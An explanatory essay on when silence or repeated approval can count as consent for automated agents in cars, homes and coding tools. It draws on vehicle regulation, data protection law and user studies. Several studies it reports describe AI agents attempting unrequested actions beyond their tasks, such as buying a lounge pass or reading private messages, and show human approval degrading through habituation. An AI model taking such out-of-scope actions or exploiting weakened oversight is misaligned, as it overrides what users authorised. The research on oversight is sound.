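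A designer can settle most of these conditions in advance by choosing the length of the countdown and the size of the button. But the person's awareness can vary from one occasion to the next, so the agent needs some evidence of it every time it relies on silence.

### Three grounds for changing lanes

Drivers are a favourable case for treating silence as agreement, because they are supposed to be awake, facing forwards and ready to act, and a car can check some of this. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that control steering and speed together while the driver supervises and remains responsible. Such rules apply in the EU and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States or Canada.

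A "manoeuvre" in the regulation is a movement that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Paragraph 5.3.7.2.1.1 of the 2024 text allows one only if the system has not detected that the driver is disengaged, and only on one of three grounds:

- The driver commanded the manoeuvre.
- The driver acknowledged the system's intention, for a manoeuvre that needs confirmation.
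- The driver had sufficient notice to react, for a manoeuvre that the system initiates.

A car comes up behind a slow lorry. Under the first ground, the driver orders a lane change and the car makes it. Under the second, the display shows a proposal to overtake, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car stays in its lane. Under the third, the display shows a notice that the car will overtake, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car moves out.

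The same silence stops the manoeuvre in the second case and allows it in the third. The only difference is what the car displayed beforehand, and the driver has to recognise whether that message was a question or an announcement. A driver who mistakes an announcement for a question will do nothing, intending to refuse, and the car will pull out. This is a form of mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which automated functions are active or who is in control.

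The third ground requires notice and does not mention agreement. But the system is off each time the engine starts, and only a deliberate action by the driver can turn it on. Unlike Hume's passenger, a driver who stays silent on the motorway has at least chosen to use the system on that journey.

Even an explicit yes has limits. Under the 2024 text, the car may not begin a manoeuvre the driver has confirmed if the path is obstructed or the reason for the manoeuvre no longer exists. If the driver approves overtaking a lorry and the lorry then leaves the road, the approval lapses. A home agent could follow the same rule. Suppose a resident taps "yes" to heating because the room is at 15 degrees, but the room has warmed up by the time the boiler is ready. The agent should leave the heating off, because the resident agreed to it as a remedy for a cold room.

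### How the rules for silent drivers developed

The 2024 text recognised system-initiated manoeuvres but barely regulated them. The system had to give notice, at least three seconds ahead where possible, but the paragraph for detailed requirements contained only the word "Reserved". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, regulators later adopted an amendment removing references to these manoeuvres, apparently from this original version, to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. The stated reason was that nobody had yet proposed approving such manoeuvres under that version. Forty-one countries voted for the change and none against.

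The next version, the 01 series of amendments, added the missing requirements. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), which the regulators amended before adopting it, contains the main ones. The driver must have enough time to reject an announced manoeuvre and an easily accessible way to do so. After a rejection, the system may not start the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. It may not start any manoeuvre within seven seconds of telling the driver to look at the road. It may initiate manoeuvres only on highways, meaning roads with a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists, and only while it still requires hands on the wheel.

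The proposal also requires drivers to acknowledge, while the car is stationary, that they have read and understood the information about the system. The car must ask for this at least once a month, or every three months if it can tell its users apart, and it can stop asking a driver it recognises as having already done so. This matters for Simmons's first condition, because drivers can't treat an announcement as a chance to object unless they know that the car makes such announcements. But an acknowledgement is weak evidence of understanding, and according to the regulation's own introduction, no rule can guarantee that drivers understand the information.

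In one respect, the proposal is stricter about silence than about an explicit yes. Its preconditions for a manoeuvre include a clear path, a continuing reason and a recent glance by the driver in the appropriate direction. If the system initiates the manoeuvre, it "shall not" proceed unless these are met. If the driver has confirmed the manoeuvre, the system "shall aim" not to proceed unless they are met, wording that the regulation reserves for requirements that may not always be achievable. The stricter rule for silence is sensible because the system needs more evidence from elsewhere when the driver has said nothing.

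The 01 series itself became law through silence. Officials sent the amendments to the participating countries on 26 March 2025, none expressed disagreement within six months, and the amendments became binding on 26 September (United Nations, 2025). This procedure easily meets Simmons's conditions, because the governments received formal notice, had half a year to consult their engineers, and knew both the deadline and how to object. By contrast, a driver may have only three seconds to object, during which a car at 130 kilometres an hour travels about 108 metres.

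GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that a further version, the 02 series, was adopted at the June sessions. If it follows the same six-month procedure, it will become binding around the turn of the year at the earliest.

| Version | What a driver's silence permits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Named as a ground for manoeuvres, but without detailed rules | In force from 22 September 2024 |
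| 01 series | Manoeuvres on highways, with hands on the wheel | Binding from 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series | Manoeuvres on motorways with hands off, and on all roads with hands on | Adopted June 2026 |

The entry for the 02 series follows a summary by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety and opposed the change. According to that summary, a car may now announce a lane change on a city street and make it if the driver does nothing. A city driver has more to watch than a motorway driver, and so has less attention to spare for the car's announcements.

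### Watching the road and paying attention

ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that the main safeguard, eye-tracking to check that the driver is looking ahead, can't detect when the driver is thinking about something else. The regulation's introduction acknowledges that its monitoring, which looks for physical signs of disengagement, is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

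This objection casts doubt on whether the driver meets the awareness condition for consent. A distracted driver may not notice the announcement, and the system will take the resulting silence as permission to proceed. Even an attentive driver might miss it, because the 2024 text does not count the dashboard as an area that drivers need to watch. Someone who looks steadily at the road satisfies the monitoring but may never see an announcement on the dashboard. The 01 series requires an appropriate glance, which is better evidence of awareness, because a driver who has just looked in the mirror before a lane change has probably noticed that one is coming.

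Before regulators agreed the 01 series, Frank Mütze, ETSC's automation specialist, argued in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (2024) that drivers who trust a system too much may watch a hazard develop and still not intervene, because they believe the car will deal with it. These drivers have seen what is happening, so their silence is informed in that sense. But it reflects confidence in the car's judgement, and the rules depend on drivers judging the situation independently.

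Reliability makes this worse. Mütze discusses a study which found that users of Tesla's Autopilot stayed attentive, apparently because the system made mistakes often enough to keep them alert. If so, as a system improves, its drivers' silence becomes weaker evidence that they have checked anything. Mütze adds that nobody could accept a rule requiring cars to fail regularly. Similarly, after a heating agent has guessed well for three months, a resident will probably stop reading the clock, and the veto period will still run every night with nobody using it.

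Mütze concludes that regulators should prohibit system-initiated manoeuvres in assisted driving until scientists agree that they are safe. Fully automated systems, which the driver does not have to supervise, could change lanes without raising this difficulty. Mütze exempts emergency functions, such as steering to a safe stop when the driver is unresponsive. That exemption is reasonable, because a driver who has fainted can't agree to anything, and the danger justifies stopping the car.

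Regulators came closest to replying in January 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked the working party on automated vehicles whether evidence showed that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the rules answered that each new version added uses for the technology and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. The working party's chair said that the regulation was expected to improve safety and that data from any delegation would be welcome. Norway kept its reservations, saying the new permissions might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving.

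The task force chair's answer explains why the rules changed so often, but it doesn't address whether a silent driver has noticed anything. The rules partly address this by combining gaze monitoring with warnings, a veto period and the power to override at any time. Regulators are also still tightening the monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes an amendment to the 01 series that would rule out starting a manoeuvre when the driver has been disengaged for more than two seconds. The working party adopted it in May and sent it for a vote in November. The stricter eye check would help with a driver who is looking at a phone, but not with one who is daydreaming.

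The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, agrees with ETSC on this point. Its driver-assistance ratings require the driver to start or confirm every lane change. The institute told Mütze that nobody knows which safeguards would keep a driver sufficiently involved when a car acts on its own, and that carmakers should therefore bear the burden of proof. On present evidence, this is the stronger position for lane changes, where a missed announcement could lead to a crash within seconds. It is weaker for actions such as switching on a reading lamp, which the person will notice and can easily reverse.

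### What turning the wheel means

If silence is to count as agreement, people need a way to refuse, and in a car the most natural way is to take over. But a driver who turns the wheel while the car is steering may mean either "move over a little" or "stop steering". Someone who moves the car to the left of its lane to give a lorry more room probably wants the car to keep steering, while someone who does so because the car is drifting towards the lorry may want it to stop.

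The 2024 text gives each pedal a fairly definite meaning. Braking harder than the system means "stop controlling speed until I tell you otherwise", so the system must give way and may not resume until the driver takes a separate action. Accelerating means "faster for now", so the system gives way and then resumes. The meaning of steering is less settled. The driver's input takes priority, and overriding the system must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight. But the system may stay active throughout and may allow for small corrections, such as steering round a pothole, and the text leaves the rest to manufacturers.

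Carmakers differ on whether steering assistance should continue when the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) compares four systems on sale in the United States. Ford's and Nissan's continued to help when the driver steered within the lane. Tesla's Autopilot stopped steering until the driver switched it on again. General Motors' Super Cruise also stopped, but it could resume by itself, sometimes after a delay, once the driver had re-centred the car in the lane and let go of the wheel.

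Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, asked 1,260 owners of these vehicles what they expected. They recruited about 315 owners for each manufacturer between August 2023 and March 2024. To take part, owners had to use the system at least sometimes and be able to find its main indicators in a picture of their dashboard. Each owner watched a video of a driver moving gently from one side of the lane to the other, and said how their own system would respond.

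Most owners in every group thought the system would stay on. This was correct for Ford and Nissan vehicles but not for Tesla and General Motors ones. Only a small minority in any group thought steering would switch the system off completely. The average owner had had the vehicle for more than a year, and at least seven in ten in each group used the system on every or nearly every drive. A Tesla owner who nudged the wheel to adjust the car's position would have told the system to stop, most likely without intending to, and might have kept expecting its help.

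The survey also suggests that the meaning a manufacturer gives to an override affects how willing people are to make one. Mueller and colleagues showed owners videos of a car about to pass a pickup truck towing a trailer. The truck ran along the edge of its lane in one video and first swerved in and out in another. For these two videos, owners of systems that stay on were 40 and 48 per cent less likely than other owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel, and 26 and 29 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side. On an empty road, the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they said they would keep their hands off.

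Those percentages make the differences sound larger than they were. With the swerving truck, 9 per cent of Tesla owners and 11 per cent of General Motors owners chose to have no hands on the wheel, against 7 per cent for Ford and 3 per cent for Nissan. The owners were predicting their own behaviour from a video, and people who choose a Tesla may differ from people who choose a Nissan in other ways. However, each pair of manufacturers included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, so the result is not simply a contrast between those two types.

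The institute's lead researcher offered the plausible explanation that people are reluctant to intervene if they have to reactivate the system every time. In Simmons's terms, a system that shuts down when the driver steers makes dissent more burdensome. That burden is far less serious than the "extremely harmful" consequences that would void consent, but it can still suppress objections, and a designer who counts the remaining objections will overestimate how happy people are.

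Turning down a thermostat is ambiguous in the same way. A resident who turns it down to 19 degrees gives no reason, and may be objecting to the higher temperature, to any more automatic heating that night, or to automatic heating altogether. The interpretations that give the agent the most freedom are also the most convenient for its maker. A cautious agent would accept 19 degrees and make no further changes that night, much as the 01 series forbids a car to repeat a manoeuvre that the driver has just rejected. It could then ask in the morning, when a question is little trouble, whether the resident wants automatic heating to continue. The clock could also offer "Cooler" and "Stop" buttons from the start, so that the agent doesn't have to guess.

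### Data protection law

By contrast, European data protection law does not treat silence as consent. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". Recital 32, in the introduction that explains the articles, states that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity should not constitute consent.

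The EU's Court of Justice applied this in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment, which concerned a lottery website where users had to untick a box to refuse cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, partly because a user might not have read the accompanying text or even noticed the box. ETSC's complaint about drivers is much the same, since a driver who does nothing may never have seen the message. The court refused to infer anything from inaction, while the vehicle regulators try to find out whether the person was looking.

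A home agent may therefore need two kinds of answer to one prompt. Suppose the clock shows "Heating to 19° in 2 minutes. Voice recordings will help improve this service." If the company relies on consent for the recordings, the resident's silence cannot count as consent, even if the household has agreed that silence is enough for the heating. Putting the heating and the recordings in one notice would also make it hard to show that the consent was specific.

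The GDPR also lets a company use personal data without consent on other legal grounds, such as a contract with the person or the company's "legitimate interests". A person can object to processing based on legitimate interests, and this right works somewhat like a veto. But the law does not treat failing to object as consent, and the company has to show that the person's interests do not outweigh its own. This is more candid than calling silence agreement, because whoever wants to act still has to justify it.

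Article 7(3) adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Many household products would have trouble meeting this requirement if it applied to their actions as well as their data. A resident who switched on automatic heating with one tap should be able to switch it off with one tap, without searching four menus or calling the company. Simmons required only that dissent be reasonably easy. The GDPR's test is stricter and simpler to check, because a designer can count the steps needed to give and withdraw consent.

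The two bodies of law differ partly because the stakes differ. A lane change is visible, lasts a few seconds, and happens in front of someone whose job is to watch for it. The use of a voice recording is invisible and may continue for years, so the person has no later chance to notice and object. Heating lies somewhere between them.

### When the electricity company adjusts the thermostat

Some households already have a version of the silent veto. On hot afternoons, many American electricity companies reduce demand by raising the temperature setting on participating customers' air conditioners by a few degrees. Customers usually join in return for a credit on their bill. The change stands unless they override it at the thermostat, which they can normally do.

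People generally enrol in such a programme explicitly, so Simmons's test applies to each individual change. Anyone standing at the thermostat can easily dissent, and the usual penalty is small, perhaps losing part of a bill credit. The awareness condition is harder to meet, because an adult who signed up in March may have forgotten by July, and a tenant, a child or a visitor may never have known. Some people will be asleep or out. In June 2021, local television in Houston reported on a family who woke from a nap in an overheated house and only then learned that the power company's programme had adjusted their thermostat.

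Customers can also lose the right to override when they most need it. On 30 August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado could not change their thermostats for several hours. The company had declared an energy emergency during hot weather. It told the Denver station KMGH that this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers had been unable to override, and that the programme was voluntary. That defence can apply only to customers' decision to enrol. They had no way to dissent during those hours, so their silence failed Simmons's fourth condition and gave no further permission.

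Override rates need the same care. Suppose a company adjusts 10,000 thermostats and 1,000 households override the change. The company might report that 90 per cent accepted. If nobody was at home in 4,000 of the households, 17 per cent of the rest refused. If half of those at home didn't know they could override the change, a third of those who did know refused. Customers can't work out the last two rates if the company publishes only the 90 per cent figure.

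*Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour* (2021), by Meredith Fowlie and colleagues, describes a large experiment in Sacramento, where the local utility offered customers electricity prices that varied with the time of day. The utility randomly assigned customers either to a group that had to sign up or to a group that was enrolled automatically and could leave. About a fifth of the first group signed up, while more than nine in ten of the second group stayed. Because the assignment was random, the two groups' preferences should have been similar, so roughly seven in ten customers would have kept whichever default the utility set.

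The experiment concerned prices, which people may find harder to judge than the temperature of their own living room. The automatically enrolled customers also used less electricity at expensive times, so at least some of them knew about the change. But more than 90 per cent of customers participated when enrolled automatically, although only a fifth were willing to ask for the programme. A household agent would overstate agreement in a similar way if it started with automatic heating switched on and counted everyone who left it on as having agreed.

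## Repeated approvals and permissions given in advance

An agent can ask for explicit approval before every action so that it never treats silence as consent. However, people pay less attention to a prompt after seeing it many times, an effect called habituation. Alternatively, a person can give standing permission in advance for a class of actions, within stated limits, so that the agent asks only about the rest. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly with software agents, and both protect people less than one might expect.

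### Asking every time

Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, edits a developer's files and runs commands on their computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before doing either. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which users stopped paying close attention. By August they were approving 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

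Careful users could also have produced these rates, since someone who reads every request will still approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 are harmless and wanted. The rise from 93 to 97 per cent may mean that the tool improved, or that its approval prompts began to cover different actions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so they were willing to refuse when a question engaged them.

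A better test of attention is to show people a request that any careful reader would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

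The decline fits habituation, but repetition can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command would not damage anything of their own. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works poorly.

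Frequent prompts also lead people to opt out of them. As of June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. They are standing permissions too, but people probably wrote many of them to stop the prompts, without thinking much about limits.

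### Trust, workload or habit

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, completing 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, while the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent and the number of words in them by 28 per cent.

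One explanation is that the agents earned the reviewers' trust by writing better code. If the code had improved for everyone, approvals should have risen with the calendar date. Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval much better than the date did, although the two are hard to separate because experience builds up over time. They did not measure the code's quality directly, so they could not rule this explanation out.

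Workload seems an unlikely explanation. The median time between the submission of code and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. But if overload had made reviewers more lenient, they should also have approved more of the code written by people. In the same projects, the approval rate for that code fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most, and they argue that people who had simply come to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone with good reason to trust a source will sensibly check it less. An approval also tends to need fewer comments than a request for changes, so comments would probably fall as approvals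 rose, whatever the cause. The study shows that scrutiny declined, but it doesn't establish that the decline was a mistake.

### From coding tools to homes and cars

The exact percentages from these studies probably don't apply to a household. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, while a heating agent might ask one question a night. "Bedroom to 19°?" is also much easier to understand than a line of code, and the resident will feel the result, whereas the testers never saw their mistakes do any damage. But a resident in bed may be half asleep, and one prompt a night still adds up to 365 a year. None of these studies tested whether people habituate to prompts a day apart.

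The warning about reflexive approval applies more directly to cars. If drivers had to confirm every lane change they did not start themselves, as IIHS wants, a long motorway journey could require dozens of confirmations. A driver could learn to press the button without checking the mirror. The glance check in the UN rules reduces this risk, and a home agent can similarly check a user's yes against its sensor data.

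Anthropic's method of testing may apply to home devices better than its numbers do. With a household's prior agreement, a manufacturer could occasionally display an absurd proposal, such as heating the bedroom to 35 degrees, and do nothing if somebody accepted it. The acceptance rate would show how reliable the household's other approvals were.

### Permission requests during a conversation

Malkin, Wagner and Egelman (2022) tested permission requests in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants*. They recruited 23 pairs of people who already knew each other, mostly couples and relatives. Each pair talked over a video call about cooking dinner, weekend plans and a holiday, while a researcher simulated an assistant that listened continuously and displayed useful information, such as recipes or the weather.

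Before an app could send anything it had heard to the internet, the screen displayed a request and a bell sounded. If somebody wondered aloud whether it was warm in Hawaii, for example, the weather app would ask to share the word "Hawaii". Participants answered by saying "allow" or "deny". Participants tried three designs, and the researchers described a fourth, called auditing.

| Design | When it asks | Reaction |
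|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Whenever an app wants to share something | Everyone found the requests too frequent |
| Rules | Until the person chooses "always allow" or "always deny" for an app and a type of information | Popular with people who wanted more control, but nearly half were confused |
| Learning | Once or twice for each app, after which the assistant predicts the answer | A slight majority preferred it to Rules, but some would not hand over the decision |
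| Auditing (described only) | Never, but people can review what it shared | Most liked the idea, though few had used a similar review screen in the earlier sessions |

Some people wondered whether "always allow" applied to one app or to every app that wanted the same information. The rules lasted indefinitely, but one participant assumed they would reset after a day. An "always" option on a bedside clock would be just as unclear, since it could refer to this temperature, this room or anything the agent might do about the cold.

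In each session, one app asked for something it didn't need. A bedtime story app, for example, might request a remark about dinner. Participants approved fewer than a quarter of these requests, mainly through inattention or habituation. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because the requests were easy to understand and obviously out of place. The sessions also lasted only five or ten minutes, with a researcher on the call.

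Participants who refused a legitimate request usually did so because they didn't need the service, such as directions to a place they knew. These refusals reflected what they wanted at that moment more than what they would permit.

Participants worried much more about what the assistant might do, such as buy tickets or message a friend, than about what would happen to their data. Malkin and colleagues therefore recommend that an assistant get approval at the time of any action that does more than display information. A household that followed this advice strictly would have to approve every change to the heating, which would bring back the problem of frequent prompts.

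### What a standing permission contains

Several recent proposals describe what a permission given in advance should include. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), people should know which agent they are authorising, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, which actions it may take and which need separate confirmation. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds conditions that must hold when the agent acts, including start and expiry times. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permissions by default only for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse.

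A standing permission for the bedroom might look like this:

| Part | What the household agrees to |
|---|---|
| Action | Raise the heating |
| Place | The bedroom only |
| Time | Between 10 pm and 6 am |
| Amount | At most 2 degrees a night, never above 20 degrees, and for no more than 90 minutes |
| Conditions | The window is closed and the baby's room is no warmer than 19 degrees |
| Expiry | 31 March |
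| Withdrawal | Turning the thermostat down ends the permission for that night, and one tap in the app ends it for good |
| Everything else | The agent asks, and does nothing if it gets no answer |

The agent compares each proposed action with the table, and the action must satisfy every line. A near miss fails, so the agent may not heat the room to 21 degrees even if every other condition is met. Ordinary code can make most of these checks, because they involve only a clock, thermometers and a window sensor.

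Suppose the resident mutters "it's freezing in here" when the bedroom is at 15 degrees and the window is closed. The agent has permission to heat the room to 17 degrees, but it still has to decide whether the remark was about the heating. If the window is open, the permission doesn't cover heating the room, and it never covers closing the window. In that case the clock could show "Close window, heat to 17°?", and if the resident doesn't reply, the agent leaves the window and the heating as they are.

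The expiry date protects people who have forgotten what they agreed to, since they may not notice that an old permission is still in force. If a useful permission lapses, the bedroom gets cold and somebody renews it. But a household might discover that a permission for rare emergencies, such as freezing pipes, had lapsed only after a pipe burst, so the agent should ask them to renew it well before it ends.

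Withdrawing a permission should also stop anything already under way. *Delegation Rights* recommends this for pending automated actions. In the bedroom example, the agent should stop heating the room as well as ignore the next remark. However, *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which two permissions can cover the same access, so deleting one may not end it. If a household had also allowed the agent to heat any room below 16 degrees, the agent could still heat the bedroom below that temperature after the bedroom permission was deleted. After each deletion, the app should therefore list what the agent can still do.

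*AC4A* also lets people describe a permission in ordinary language, such as access to their calendar for July. A language model converts the description into a formal permission, which they can check and edit before it takes effect. That check would matter for a request like "warm the bedroom a bit at night this winter", because the model has to choose numbers for "a bit", "night" and "winter". The household needs to approve those numbers as well as the sentence.

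### Building a permission from one approval

*Options, Not Clicks* explains how ConLeash, the guard that enforces limits typed in ordinary language, can also turn a single approval into a standing permission. ConLeash describes each action by what it accesses, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. When a person approves an action, they can choose how far the approval extends, for example to one file or to the whole folder. Later actions run without a prompt if they stay within the approved limits on all four counts. Otherwise, ConLeash prompts the person again.

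The 16 people in the trial chose "always allow" in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3 per cent with a conventional prompt, where that choice approved every future use of a tool. ConLeash let 41.9 per cent of the agent's actions go ahead without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them. Before the trial, 13 of the 16 said they normally chose "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Such people will probably grant broad permissions anyway, so narrower options should limit the damage.

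ConLeash's developers also replayed 50 real work sessions and identified 291 actions that exceeded what the user had approved earlier. ConLeash flagged 278 of them, while a conventional "always allow" would have allowed all 291. The developers identified these actions using ConLeash's own definition of a limit, so the result shows that ConLeash applies its definition reliably, but users may have been happy with many of the actions. ConLeash also can't yet handle time limits such as "allow for today", which the bedroom permission depends on.

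### Rules that people write themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how many unrequested actions people blocked. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

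One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an automated check let some actions through and sent the rest, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action |
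|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated check | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules written by the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

User-written rules reduced prompts by about 40 per cent compared with asking every time, but they blocked fewer of the actions that nobody had requested, a difference of 20.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The rules did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

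The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the agent still had to ask them about those actions. They approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. The firmer rules worked better, as "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions and "allow" rules let 15 through.

Yan's study can't show why this group approved so many of the actions. Part of the difference in approval rates may come from who saw the prompts, because people who chose "never" for a category weren't asked about it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the group also allowed more unrequested actions overall. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, since they reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups even though they blocked less.

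Approving an action that nobody requested isn't necessarily a mistake, because people have the authority to accept a good suggestion. When the agent asked to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of its tasks, all 31 people it asked in the rules group said yes, as did 30 of the 34 who had to decide on each action individually. The study measured how closely the agent kept to its original tasks, not how much harm it did. The day was imaginary and the sessions took about 11 minutes, so nobody lost money or had time to tire of the rules.

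Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this experiment. Both designs that reduced the number of prompts had higher approval rates than asking every time. Habituation may not matter in a short session, but a designer can't assume that people will scrutinise the prompts that remain.

People were much more willing to settle future decisions with ConLeash than in Yan's study. ConLeash's participants were responding to a specific action and could choose narrow limits, whereas Yan's had to write broad rules for actions they had not yet seen. The groups also differed in other ways; for example, ConLeash's participants already used AI agents. Still, the comparison suggests that a home agent should wait until a permission is relevant before proposing it. A question like "Heat the bedroom to 18° on nights like last night?" is easier to answer than a general one about heating during set-up.

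### When circumstances change

A sensible rule can become wrong within a few months. Suppose the household agrees to the bedroom permission in October, then moves the baby's cot into the bedroom in January. The window is closed, the baby's old room is cool and the date is before 31 March, so every condition still holds. But the parents accepted a limit of 20 degrees because only adults slept there. Nobody recorded that reason, so the agent cannot check whether it still applies.

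Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests from AI agents. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent and where it was running. A written rule usually captures only some of these considerations, and a broad rule is especially likely to miss something. In Yan's study, setting spending to "allow" would have let the agent buy the airport ride the user needed but also the lounge pass, while "never" would have blocked both.

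Some participants may have chosen "ask" for this reason. Every action involving private information in Yan's simulated day was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with any task. But 23 of the 35 people in the rules group chose "ask" for that category. They didn't know what would happen that day, so keeping the decision open was reasonable even though it protected them less.

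A household can reduce the problem by writing its assumptions into the permission. The bedroom permission could name the people who normally sleep there and lapse when the household tells the agent that this has changed. That only works if somebody remembers to tell the agent, which is another reason to give the permission an expiry date.

People also need to be able to change a permission as soon as it no longer suits them. Michael and Roesner (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents and found that only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission. They also tried five commercial agents, which mostly did better. But in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without access, while old ones still had it when reopened.

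### Predicting the next answer

Another proposal is for the agent to predict a person's answer from their earlier ones, as Wu and colleagues' system did for data sharing. This may be easier in the home, since about 85 per cent of the study's participants either allowed every smart-home request or refused every one, compared with less than half for shopping, finance and travel. However, the only smart-home tool in the study controlled lights, and people may be less consistent about heating, cameras and door locks. The system was 66.9 per cent accurate without any past decisions, and decisions from just one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

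Predictions of what a person will allow are only as reliable as the past decisions they are based on. When the agent in Wu and colleagues' study wrongly presented data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2 per cent of the time. A system trained on those answers would learn to share too much. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. Refusals can also mislead, since Malkin and colleagues found that people often refused a request because they didn't need the service just then. If a resident taps "yes" on the clock every night without reading the request, a system could predict the next tap perfectly, but its prediction wouldn't show what the resident is willing to allow.

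Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that updated their rules from users' answers and gave users no way to prevent or undo the change. The risk is greatest when a single answer becomes a general rule, especially an answer given on an unusual occasion, such as a night when the resident was ill.

Yan suggests that a system could use a pattern in someone's answers to propose a narrower rule, which takes effect only if the person confirms it. If the resident accepted 18 degrees on six of the last eight nights, the app could ask at breakfast, "Heat the bedroom to 18° between 10 pm and 6 am until the end of February?" The resident might also approve this without reading it, but the app would ask only once that season, when they are awake. If they ignore the question, the agent should keep asking each night.

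## Consent from household members, guests and bystanders

A resident who approves a heating rule can consent only for themselves. A guest in the next room has not consented, although the agent may have picked up the guest's voice and may heat the guest's room too. The guest is a bystander, a person affected or recorded by a device that someone else owns or operates. In a home with an ambient agent, everyone except the person who set it up can be a bystander.

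Owners can permit the use of their own data and property, but they can't waive another person's objections. Bystanders also have fewer chances to object. The resident chose the agent and can open its app, but a guest may not know the house has microphones. In an expert comment for the University of Oxford (2026), Janusz Swierczynski points out that phones, wearables and doorbells now give people so much data about one another that nobody can always control their own privacy.

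### People who find it hard to refuse

Knowing about the agent doesn't help a person much if they can't comfortably say no to it. In many couples, one partner chooses the devices, installs them and holds the password, and the other just lives with them. Usually this is a division of labour. But abusers have also used smart home devices against the people they live with, and an agent that treats the account holder's wishes as the whole household's would make this abuse easier.

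A baby can't consent, so its parents have to decide for it, and its safety limits what they may choose. A fifteen-year-old can have firm opinions about a microphone in the bedroom but depends on the people who put it there. Guests want to be polite, so asking a host to switch off part of the house is awkward. A nanny or cleaner who objects may lose the job.

All of these people might tap "allow" if the agent asked, whether or not they felt free to refuse. A household can reduce the pressure by not making them ask for privacy. For example, it could switch off the microphone in a room whenever a guest or worker is using the room.

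### Six facets of consent

*More than just informed* (Chiang, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested how much pressure matters compared with other defects in consent. The researchers surveyed 360 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read three of six short stories in which one person's device collects another person's data. In one, a plumber works near a customer's smart speaker. In another, a woman works from home in a living room where her husband has recently installed a motion sensor.

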